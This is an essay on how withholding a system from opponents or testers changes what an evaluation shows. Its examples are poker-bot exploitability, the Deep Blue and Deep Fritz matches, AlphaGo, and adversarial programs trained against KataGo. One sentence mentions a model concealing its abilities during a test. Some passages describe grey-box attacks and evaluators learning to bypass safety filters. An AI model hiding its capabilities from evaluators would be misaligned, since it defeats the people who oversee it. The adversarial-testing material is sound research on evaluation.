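# Secrecy before high-stakes tests: how withholding a system changes what an evaluation measures

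## What a test measures and what can be withheld from it

People who enter a system for a test usually know things about it that the other side does not. The makers of a game-playing program may keep its earlier games private until the match. A company may let outside testers use a new AI model for only a few days, through an interface that returns only text. A software vendor may know of a flaw that its auditors have not found. Such secrecy is common and often justified, but it changes what people can conclude from a result. A program's win against an opponent who has never seen it play shows some strength, but much less about how the program would do with more exposure. Exposure here means the chance for opponents, testers or the public to study or probe a system before or during a test.

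How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the result. Long before AI benchmarks existed, psychologists studied which conclusions a test result can support.

### Validity and the conclusion

Early test theory treated validity as a correlation, so a test was valid for whatever it predicted. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl considered attributes such as anxiety, for which no single outcome could settle whether a test worked. They observed that the same test may support some inferences and not others, and concluded, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick applied the same idea to any way of recording consistent behaviour, including work samples and simulations of real problems, so it extends fairly easily to a match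 or a security audit. In this sense, a test's validity is how far its result supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane broke the conclusion drawn from a test into a chain of inferences. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, sets out this chain in four steps. An assessor goes from an observed performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. If a program wins a match by four games to two, the score is clear, but we have to infer that the program would keep beating this opponent under the same rules. It is a larger inference that the program would beat other opponents, including well-prepared ones. Secrecy seldom affects the score. Keeping the program's games private weakens the inference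 to prepared opponents, and publishing only the best of many private trials weakens even the inference to another trial of the same sort.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts Kane's account of validity with one from Borsboom and colleagues, who treat validity as a feature of the instrument, for example a causal link between the attribute and the reading. Kane's account is more useful for questions about secrecy, because a match between strangers and a match between opponents who have studied each other can have the same board, rules and clock and still support different conclusions.

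AI researchers often don't justify the chain of inferences from a test score to a conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, cites a review by Bean and colleagues, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examined 445 articles on benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reported differences may be real, but most of the articles give no statistical evidence that they would hold even on a similar set of questions.

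### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Average-case performance is how well a system does against typical opponents or inputs, while worst-case performance is how well it does against someone who has studied it and is looking for its weaknesses. The two can differ greatly, even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

Take a player who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a tie. Against an opponent who picks each throw at random with equal chances, wins and losses cancel and the player breaks even. An opponent who knows the habit throws paper every time. Paper beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a quarter, so this opponent gains 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always throwing paper is the best response here, the strategy that does best against one particular, known opponent.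 (Always throwing rock would gain nothing, and always throwing scissors would lose 0.25.)

Exploitability is how much a best response gains against a strategy beyond what it would gain against perfect play. Write u(s, t) for the average score of strategy s against opponent t, and v for the average score when both sides play perfectly. Then:

exploitability of s = v − (the lowest u(s, t) that any opponent t can force)

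Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors means choosing each throw with probability one third, so v is 0. The biased player's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

The perfect player, however, also breaks even against the biased one, so their match does not expose the bias. Exposing it takes an opponent who gives up balanced play to target it. In *DeepStack*, a paper on the poker program of that name, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) use a similar example, a player who almost always throws rock, to explain why head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability.

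Discovering the habit also takes time. An observer with no prior knowledge would have to see about 32 throws before a 50% share of rock was two standard deviations above the one third expected by chance. Even an opponent who threw paper from the start would need about 44 games before the expected lead reached twice its standard deviation. In a ten-game match, a stranger would probably not discover the habit.

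Average scores hide weak spots in AI benchmarks too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% when passing a group required answering each of its four variants correctly four times, or sixteen correct answers in all. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the single-try measure and by 29.4 on the strict one. The gap widens partly because a single miss fails the whole group. Even the strict score doesn't measure the worst case, because nobody studied each tested model in order to make it fail, although at least one model on a panel used during writing had failed each question.

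### A measurement from poker

In a large game, nobody can compute the best response exactly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the poker variant in which players may bet any number of their chips, has more than 10^160 decision points. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute called local best response, which takes little computation.

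Their method is itself a poker-playing program, and it has access to the target's strategy: for any situation and any pair of private cards, the probability of each action. It starts a hand by treating every pair the target could hold as equally likely. After each action by the target, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the target would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. From this it estimates the value of each raise it could make:

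U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)]

P is the pot, f is the chance that the target folds, w is the chance of winning if the target does not fold, c is the number of chips needed to call, and a is the size of the raise. The formula makes the crude assumption that no one bets again. But the program always plays legal poker, so its average winnings can never exceed those of a true best response and are therefore a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

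Lisý and Bowling applied it to programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In the 2016 competition, margins among the top three programs were under 24. Against the informed tester, second-placed Slumbot lost about 4,020 and third-placed Act1 about 3,302, while two older programs from the University of Alberta lost even more. A player who folds every hand loses 750, less than a quarter of what any of these programs lost. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 was the least exploitable of the four.

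These figures describe play against an opponent who knows far more than any rival at the table would, so they don't forecast next year's competition. They also depended on cooperation from the teams behind the three leading programs. Lisý and Bowling approached all three, and two were able to take part before the paper's deadline. They did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable because its makers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

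An informed tester can still miss flaws. Another target used complete information about the cards but planned for only a few bet sizes. When Lisý and Bowling limited their tester to those same sizes, it lost 536 a hand, although a full best response would have won 90. With a wider choice of bets in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. Stopping after the restricted run would have produced a false negative, a test result that misses a flaw or dangerous capability.

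That caution applies to the next program, DeepStack, which beat 33 professional players by an average of 492 over 44,852 hands. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350 in every setting tried. Moravčík and colleagues left open whether DeepStack was much less exploitable than its predecessors or whether finding its weaknesses required a better search. ReBeL, the program in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), later beat local best response by 881. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Timbers and colleagues used a stronger kind of tester, a program that learns its best response by training against the target. Wang, Gleave and colleagues used a related method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) to defeat a Go program far stronger than any human.

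### What can be withheld, and from whom

In the poker study the missing item was a whole program. Other things can be missing, and they damage different conclusions.

| Withheld | Usually from | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Opponents, outside testers, the public | How it fares against people who have studied it |
| Its past behaviour, such as games, logs or earlier answers | Opponents and testers | How it fares against prepared opponents, and whether the performance on the day was typical |
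| The exact version | Testers and readers of the result | Whether findings about one version hold for the one people later use |
| Failed or mediocre trials | Readers of the result | Typical performance, which the best of many trials overstates |
| Known flaws | Testers, customers, rival contestants | How much reassurance a clean result gives |
| The test questions | The test-taker, sometimes everyone | What the score measures, since outsiders cannot check |

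Studying a system is of little use if the developer changes it afterwards, so some tests require a frozen version, which nobody may change from the time testers or opponents receive it for study until the test ends. A model may also conceal its own abilities or intentions during a test, which is separate from its developer's secrecy.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three standard terms for degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens all of the internals and lets the tester retrain the model. Definitions differ slightly between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom retraining in a separate category,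 "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and company documents. On Charnock and colleagues' terms, the poker test was roughly grey-box, since it needed the target's action probabilities but not the code that produced them. Black-box testers would have had to estimate those probabilities from a great many hands of play.

### Hidden questions and hidden systems

Test-makers hide questions because seeing them in advance can raise scores without improving the ability being tested, a problem that validity theory covers. Cronbach and Meehl write that if coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Messick calls the general problem construct-irrelevant easiness, where "construct" means the attribute the test should measure. His example is a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece the musician has already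 practised, so a good performance reveals little about sight-reading. Leaked benchmark questions raise a language model's score in the same way, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to prevent this.

A tester's knowledge of the system, by contrast, can lower the result only by exposing weaknesses the system really has. Hiding the system keeps that knowledge from affecting the score, so a test meant to support a conclusion about worst-case performance misses what it should measure. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation, which means that the assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of what it should cover.

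The right amount of access depends on who will face the system later and what they will be able to learn about it. A weakness that appears only under white-box access may be out of reach for anyone who meets the system in use, and a conclusion about ordinary users does not require searching for such weaknesses. For example, a 4,000-point exploitability matters little in a poker program that plays one short match and is then retired, but it matters a good deal in one that plays for money every night against people who keep records.

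Hiding a test's questions also makes its results harder for outsiders to check. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "a claim is unsubstantiated unless the evidence for the claim is public", and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot explain a score without results for each question. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing 112 questions, chosen to rank models almost exactly as the full set does (a rank correlation of 0.97).

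### Good reasons for secrecy

Security is the strongest reason for keeping a system closed. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters will learn how to get around those filters, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Access can also expose trade secrets. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities alone, and evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Their case relies largely on practice in other industries, which is encouraging but does not show how well the same measures would protect a frontier model.

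Secrecy can also keep preparation fair in a contest. A player who must publish a strategy while the opponent keeps one private starts at a disadvantage, and the poker figures are a rough indication of how large it can be. Equal secrecy on both sides is a reasonable way to pick a winner, but testing how a system holds up against an opponent who has studied it may require showing that opponent the system's play well before the first game.

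## Chess: Deep Blue in 1997 and Deep Fritz in 2002

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. (A win is worth one point and a draw half a point.) Kasparov had not seen any games by the version he faced. In October 2002 his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a commercial program, after practising against the same version he would meet in the match. Comparing the two results gives only weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, but there are unusually detailed accounts of what each side knew in both matches.

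### What each side knew in 1997

Kasparov had already played Deep Blue once, facing an earlier version in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, then won three and drew two. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) reports that he studied the program's play and exploited the weaknesses he found, and that most observers thought his dominance would have grown in a longer match.

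IBM's team prepared for the rematch in secret. Before the match, outsiders knew only that the team had remade its chess chips and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked on the machine full-time since August 1996. They learned afterward that several more grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas of Spain, had tested the machine, and that the IBM researcher Gerry Tesauro had used neural networks to help tune its evaluation function, the formula that scores each position. The new machine examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the old one.

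IBM could study thousands of Kasparov's games. Keene (2001), in *Brains in Bahrain*, notes that the company showed Kasparov none by the current Deep Blue, that its team changed the program after every game, and that the rules allowed no adjournments, so a long game could exhaust him but not the machine. He considered all of this legitimate under the rules of the time. Keene was about to direct the next big match between a champion and a computer, so he had some reason to make the old terms look harsh.

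Kasparov had almost no evidence of how Deep Blue had changed since their 1996 match. He had the six games from that match, played in Philadelphia, and the older games of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. A smaller machine called Deep Blue Junior had also toured the country playing exhibitions. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the project, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that Kasparov visited IBM's laboratory after the 1996 match to try out a bishop sacrifice he had considered during one of the games.

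A great deal had changed, and watching how the team made those changes would have been very revealing. Benjamin played what he called take-back chess against the machine every day. When a game went badly, he took back some moves and tried others until he found a way to beat it, and the engineers then adjusted the program to avoid the mistake. Hsu gives an example involving files, the columns of the board. Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open file, one with no pawns on it, but this often leads only to an exchange of rooks. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to line up pieces behind a closed file and open it at the best moment. Hsu built a bonus for this into the hardware, and in the second game of the rematch Deep Blue lined up its pieces this way while Kasparov defended for hours.

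### Hsu's defence of the secrecy

*Deep Blue -- Part II* (Price, 1998), a report for an online chess group, describes a talk in which Hsu explained why IBM had released no games. He said there was hardly anything to release before the first match. The chips arrived in January 1996, and the team assembled the machine only two weeks before the first game, with software it had not fully debugged. Before the rematch, the team had working chips for almost half a year and could have played some games for Kasparov to study.

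It chose not to, and Hsu justified the choice with what he called the "laughingstock" rule. The team refused any request that would have made Kasparov a laughingstock if he had made it to a human opponent in a world championship match. Contenders for the title go into seclusion for months to work on new openings, and none releases games from that period. If Kasparov had demanded the preparation games of Viswanathan Anand, who was ranked second at the time, people would have laughed at him.

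Price objected that IBM had built its opening book, the store of moves a program plays from memory, around Kasparov's published games, while Kasparov had nothing comparable to study. Hsu answered that Kasparov could study Deep Thought's many games. Price asked whether Deep Thought's 1995 loss to Fritz would have helped him, and Hsu replied that Anand no longer played as he had when he was younger either.

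There were also few complete games to hand over. Benjamin had practised mostly against Deep Blue Junior, and most of those sessions were take-back chess. Price himself conceded that these sessions "might have revealed a lot more than a string of regular games," since they usually ended with the machine in a lost position.

The laughingstock rule is convincing when applied to private preparation. Benjamin's sessions in effect produced a list of the machine's weaknesses, including some the team may not have fully repaired, and no contestant owes an opponent that. The comparison with Anand is weaker when applied to the public record. A human contender goes into seclusion with hundreds of tournament games already published, the latest perhaps a few months old, but none of the 1997 Deep Blue's games had been published. Hsu's rule applied equally to both sides, but it left Deep Blue's team knowing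 far more about Kasparov's play than he knew about the machine's.

Kasparov's proposal after the match largely avoids Hsu's objections. In a *Time* article that Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he challenged IBM to ten more games that autumn, under an independent organiser. He asked to see beforehand the logs of ten games that Deep Blue would play against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present. He would have learned roughly what any grandmaster learns from a rival's most recent tournament, and Benjamin's sessions would have stayed private. IBM declined and retired the machine, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The six games in New York are therefore the only evidence outsiders have of how strong the 1997 version was.

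### The dispute over the printouts

Kasparov also asked for printouts of Deep Blue's calculations from the match. In the second game, Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, but it played a quiet bishop move that gave him no counterplay. He did not believe a computer could find such a move and then, a few moves later, overlook a simple draw, and he suggested that people had helped it. Weeks later he was still complaining that he had not received all the printouts.

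Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue normally took about three minutes per move but spent about fifteen on this one. As it searched deeper, its score for the queen move fell because Kasparov would get compensation for the lost material. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that compensation. The draw Deep Blue missed was slightly too deep for its search to find.

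The printouts might not have settled the matter anyway. Hsu told Price that the logs the machine saved to disk during play were fairly basic and could not record what all the chess processors were doing. At another point in the same game, Deep Blue had dropped the queen move at the last minute, and Hsu could not work out from the log why. He also thought that Amir Ban, one of the programmers of the rival program Junior, had misread the printouts he examined.

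Nobody has produced evidence of cheating. The suspicion lasted partly because IBM was contestant, sponsor and host and, as Schaeffer and Plaat point out, paid everyone in an impartial role. Withholding the logs, unlike withholding earlier games, left room for doubt about the score itself, because outsiders could not check whether Deep Blue had chosen its own moves. A neutral official with a full copy of the logs could have removed much of that doubt without giving Kasparov anything to study between games.

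### What six games can establish

Deep Blue's results in the six games were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1, an average of 0.583 points a game. The standard error of that average, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from the long-run figure by chance, comes from the spread of the results:

variance = (sum of squared distances from the average) / (6 − 1) = 0.708 / 5 = 0.142

standard error = √(0.142 / 6) ≈ 0.15

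Evenly matched players would average 0.5 points per game. Deep Blue averaged 0.083 more than that, a difference of about half a standard error. Two standard errors on either side of its average give a range from 0.28 to 0.89. Under Elo, the standard chess rating system, a player rated d points higher than an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. The result is therefore consistent with a machine anywhere from about 170 points weaker than Kasparov to about 360 points stronger. For comparison, Kasparov and Kramnik were 31 points apart in 2002.

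The same uncertainty is easier to see if each game is treated as two coin tosses, with each head worth half a point to Deep Blue. With a fair coin, the players are equal and draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did. A machine equal to Kasparov would then win a six-game match 39% of the time, and would win by exactly 3.5–2.5 in 19.3% of matches. A clearly superior machine, averaging four points out of six, would win by that score in 19.1% of matches, so the final score is almost useless for telling them apart. At its average score in the match, Deep Blue would have needed about 80 games to finish two standard errors above an even score.

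Kasparov's 4–2 win in 1996, which many people took as proof of his superiority, was only one standard error from an even score. These calculations also assume that the games were independent and that the players stayed the same. Neither assumption quite held in 1997, because IBM's team altered the program between games and Kasparov wrote that the second game had left "a scar in my memory".

Even a long match would have tested Deep Blue against only one player. Schaeffer and Plaat did not think the result showed that it was better than the best human players. IBM had paid for a match with the champion and skipped the qualifying events that a human challenger must win, so nobody knew how the machine would do against other leading grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the positional style of Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's old rival, might have given it trouble.

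### Why Kasparov lost

Schaeffer and Plaat put much of the blame on Kasparov's choice of openings. As Black, he played lines he seldom used against people, and both his losses came in openings that Karpov favoured as Black. He followed the usual advice for beating computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early confrontation and wait for positional mistakes. He said the plan worked perfectly in the first game but not in any later one.

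They thought Kasparov had refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than the programs on sale in shops. Secrecy made this error of judgement easier to make, because he could not study the new machine and commercial programs were the obvious substitute.

The sixth game shows this most clearly. On his seventh move Kasparov advanced a pawn to h6, which let Deep Blue give up a knight for a pawn and a strong attack on his king. At the time, Schaeffer and Plaat guessed that he had mixed up the order of two familiar moves. Kasparov later gave a different explanation, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki. He said he knew that the sacrifice was strong but that machines did not give up a piece without a concrete return, so he expected the knight to retreat unless IBM's grandmasters had put the sacrifice into the opening book.

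Cape Argus (2024) quotes Illescas as saying that the team had told Deep Blue that morning to take the pawn if Kasparov played h6, without checking its database. Hsu says in his Computer History Museum interview that the team had examined the same position about two months earlier and found that the machine already preferred White. Commercial programs of the time did not. They put too little weight on the safety of the enemy king, so they grabbed back a pawn, let the attack fade and lost. Shortly before the match, Hsu says, someone had published an account of beating a computer from Black's side of this position. Kasparov's gamble made sense against every program he could study, but he could not study Deep Blue, and the gamble failed.

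Kasparov, who lost the match, gave this explanation long afterwards, so it deserves some caution. The sacrifice also did not decide the game by itself. According to the notes in Cape Argus, Black's position was difficult but playable until a further mistake on move eleven. Still, if Kasparov's account is right, he lost partly because he guessed wrongly about a hidden opening book. From logs of ten earlier games, he might have learned how highly Deep Blue valued an attack on the king, but not about an instruction added on the morning of the game. To learn about that, he would have needed a frozen version that included the opening book.

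Other half-points had little to do with secrecy. When Kasparov resigned the second game, he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. Chess players on the internet soon found the draw, and his own team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Both sides could see the position, although a player who knew how far ahead the machine could look might have played on instead of resigning. Kasparov also missed at least one win in the fourth game, and he drew the fifth, which many experts expected him to win.

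Deep Blue had also improved. Schaeffer and Plaat, who watched the match, thought it made fewer and less serious errors than in 1996. Secrecy kept Kasparov from preparing for this stronger opponent. It probably hurt him in the sixth game and may have affected his choice of opening in the second. But he lost the match by only one point, so the resignation alone is enough to explain the defeat, and nobody can say that he would have won if he had seen the ten logs.

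### Kramnik and the frozen version

The organisers of Kramnik's match, held in Bahrain, set out to reverse most of these terms. Frans Morsch, Fritz's programmer, had to freeze his code before the match. Kramnik received a copy of the program to practise against and could train on the same eight-processor computer that Fritz would use. If a game reached move 56, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with Fritz itself, which could show him the moves it was likely to play. The Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002) sets out these conditions and describes them as stacked heavily in Kramnik's favour.

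Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase, the Hamburg company that sells Fritz, defended the arrangement in *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* (ChessBase, 2002). He argued that people learn and draw conclusions, and that a match against a computer should give them the chance to do so. He came close to saying that the match should test the program against someone who has studied it, although ChessBase also had a product to publicise.

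If a frozen program always answers the same moves in the same way, an opponent can find one winning game at home and repeat it. Kasparov's website raised this problem in 2001, when the match was still planned for that October. The attacks of 11 September later forced a postponement. *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) records the organisers' answers. Fritz's team could choose a different opening from its book for each game and add up to ten ply of new analysis between games (a ply is one move by one side). To check that nobody had altered the rest of the program, the arbiter would give it a set of test positions and compare its answers with those from before the match. Any difference would need an explanation that satisfied both the arbiter and Kramnik's team.

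Accounts disagree on how long Kramnik had the final version. The Mail & Guardian reports that Morsch froze his code "several months" before the match, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2002* says Kramnik received that exact version. Reports from 2002 suggest he had it for weeks. In April, Wüllenweber promised him the program "a month in advance", and Kramnik said he could decide on a strategy only once he had it. ChessBase's *Searching for Vladimir Kramnik* (2002), published on 21 September, describes him at a two-week training camp with the final version and the match computer. The first game was on 4 October.

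Kramnik had also spent the second half of August preparing, so he may have had the final version for as long as seven weeks, but the evidence is clear for only about two. He had known earlier versions for much longer. In August 2001 the organisers had sent his team a copy, addressed to his assistant Illescas, who had helped IBM four years before. Anyone could also buy Fritz 7 on CD.

### How the 2002 match went

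In training, Kramnik tried the slow style that was supposed to confuse computers and found that it no longer worked. After the match he told Greengard (2002), in *Mig talks to Kramnik*, that he had found he could outplay the program in certain strategic endgames. The players exchanged queens by move nine in each of the first three games, which suited him. He won two of those games and led 3–1 after four. In the first game Fritz won a pawn but did not detect that its king could never get through to use it. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) describes the gloom of the Fritz team, who saw the flaw but could not fix it during the match.

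They could still choose the openings, and in the second half they chose better. Kohlmeyer (2022) notes in *20 years ago*, a reporter's memoir of the match, that the early queen exchanges stopped. In the last four games, the queens stayed on the board until at least move 33 or the end of the game. Kramnik told Greengard that he was no longer getting the positions he wanted. He lost the fifth game after one bad mistake and the sixth after a daring knight sacrifice. Some analysts believed he had resigned the sixth game in a drawn position, but Kramnik disagreed. By then he was also tired, in heat of up to 40 degrees. The last two games were draws.

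The freeze therefore covered the program but not the people behind it, who learned from Kramnik much as he had learned from Fritz. A stricter test of worst-case performance would have fixed the opening choices too. Kramnik might then have won repeatedly with one prepared game, which would have shown a real weakness in the program but been a poor guide to how well it played in general. The rules in Bahrain were a compromise between testing worst-case performance and testing general strength.

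Kasparov had expected the terms to decide the match. In ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002), he called a Kramnik victory "actually pre-decided" and said he would accept only a convincing one. The 4–4 result counts against that prediction and is probably the most useful evidence from Bahrain. After a few weeks with a frozen version, the match hardware and a team of grandmasters, Kramnik was still far from a best response to Fritz. Kasparov, who was about to play a match against Junior, asked for none of the advantages Kramnik had received.

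### The 2006 rematch and the limits of the comparison

Kramnik played a newer Deep Fritz over six games in Bonn in November and December 2006. According to the rules reprinted by Chess Daily News, he could again adjourn long games to the next day. He could also see Fritz's opening book on a screen while the program was playing from it, a privilege Kasparov had never asked for. The screen showed every move in the book for the current position, the results of earlier grandmaster games and the weight Fritz gave to each move. US Chess' *Computer Questioners* adds that the Fritz team could make only limited changes to the book, with the arbiter present. With this access, Kramnik would hardly have needed to make a guess like Kasparov's in his last game against Deep Blue.

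Before the match Kramnik said he had found "a few tiny weaknesses" in a program much stronger than the one in Bahrain. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) reports that he lost 4–2, with four draws and two defeats. In one of the defeats he overlooked a checkmate on the next move, a mistake that seeing the opening book could not prevent.

| Match | What the human could study | Human's points per game | Standard error |
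|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1996 | Games by Deep Blue's predecessor | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Kasparov, 1997 | Games by earlier versions | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Kramnik, 2002 | The frozen version, for weeks | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Kramnik, 2006 | The opening book, during play | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The best human result of the four matches was Kasparov's in 1996, when he knew least about his opponent. The worst came ten years later, when Kramnik could read Fritz's openings off a screen. This is the opposite of what we would expect if exposure to the program were the main influence on the results. But programs improved so much over the decade that their improvement could easily hide any benefit from access.

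The comparison between 1997 and 2002 has the same weakness. Kramnik and Kasparov had different styles, and Kramnik had five more years of experience with computer chess. Nobody knows which program was stronger. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and Deep Fritz about three million, but Fritz was better at selecting which lines to examine. Kramnik had let Fritz replay Deep Blue's games on a notebook computer and thought its suggested moves were better in almost every position. Kasparov replied that nobody could verify this, because Deep Blue no longer existed. If Kramnik was right, he drew with a stronger program than the one that beat Kasparov, and his access may have helped him a good deal. If Fritz was weaker, that may explain the draw without any help from access.

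Kramnik scored 0.08 points a game more than Kasparov had, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.20. To detect a difference this small with reasonable confidence, organisers would need about 160 games under each set of terms, with the same player and program in both.

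## Go: AlphaGo's matches and later attacks on open programs

The chess matches were too short to show how much access to a program helps an opponent. Go provides better evidence, because researchers have played thousands of games against a strong program that anyone can download. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

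### What Lee Sedol could study

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind published a paper on the program in January 2016, and about six weeks later AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won more titles than anyone else in the previous decade. Lee could study the five games against Fan, which was more than IBM had given Kasparov, but those games came from a version of AlphaGo that was five months old.

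Professional players used the same games to forecast the result. They gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison, who had worked on the program. In the event, as Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, AlphaGo won four games to one. If its chance in each game had really been 10%, the probability of winning at least four out of five would have been:

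5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005

If AlphaGo had a 10% chance of winning each game, it would win at least four of five games in about one match in 2,200. At 5% a game, it would do so in about one in 33,000. The forecasters were almost certainly wrong about the program Lee faced, not just unlucky.

They may have been right about the program that played Fan. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports a talk in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said the version that played Lee could give the Fan version three handicap stones. These are extra stones the weaker player places before the game starts. Silver warned that handicaps between programs do not convert directly into handicaps between people. Even so, Lee had prepared for a much weaker opponent than the one he met.

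DeepMind knew more about AlphaGo's strength than Lee did. Its internal tests made the team confident, but Maddison said that the Fan games were still its only measurement against a human. The match itself left much uncertainty, since four wins out of five are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true winning rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

Lee's one win came in the fourth game, after he had seen the current version play three. The turning point seems to have been his 78th move, which AlphaGo had given a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. Having seen those three games may not explain the win, since Lee lost the fifth game after seeing four. Maddison thought it would be hard to work out which weakness had caused AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game. To find out, someone would have to set up the position again and try variations against the program, which only DeepMind could do.

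### The Master games

In late December 2016 an unknown player called Master(P) began beating leading professionals in fast games on two online servers. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that it won more than 50 games, including one against Ke Jie, the world number one. Another game may have counted as a tie because the opponent lost connection. The Chinese professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could win. On 4 January DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, revealed that Master was a new prototype of AlphaGo. Okun puts the full unbeaten run at 60 games.

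Many players had guessed that Master was a program but could not be sure whose. Chinese and South Korean teams were also working on Go programs, so opponents could not tell whether studying AlphaGo's published games would help. Unlike Lee, they did not have weeks of notice, and the fast games left little time to adapt. Later opponents could study Master's earlier games, but the run lasted only about a week.

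Hassabis said the games were meant to test the prototype, which a company has good reason to do before an official match. Anonymity also meant that if Master had lost badly, DeepMind could have said nothing, and outsiders might never have known whose program it was.

The results are still strong evidence of average-case performance. A program that lost 5% of its games to such opponents would have less than a 5% chance of playing 60 without a loss. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom told Scientific American that fast play favours computers, but he still expected the results to be a good guide to slow games. The results are much weaker evidence of worst-case performance, because no opponent had been able to study the prototype.

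The reveal gave players far more to study, since AlphaGo had played only about a dozen public games before. Ke Jie had more than four months with the Master games before he played an official match against AlphaGo in May 2017. He lost all three games, the first by half a point. Professionals had noticed that AlphaGo tended to let opponents catch up when it was ahead, so the small margin is weak evidence that he came close to winning.

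Anyone can still study the official matches. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) includes a record of every game against Fan, Lee and Ke. But these records contain only the positions that came up, so they do not show what AlphaGo would have done in a position that no professional would think of creating.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Anyone can run it and download earlier versions from throughout its training. Wang and colleagues used this access to train a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

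KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries out sequences of moves. Its size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

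The researchers kept one version of KataGo fixed and gave the adversary grey-box access, meaning it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output but could not see the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The adversary's own network started from random weights. It played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

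A Go program normally plans ahead by choosing its opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so it could plan around mistakes that a good human player would never make. Game records alone would not have been enough for this, because the planning required KataGo's response in huge numbers of positions that never occur in a real game.

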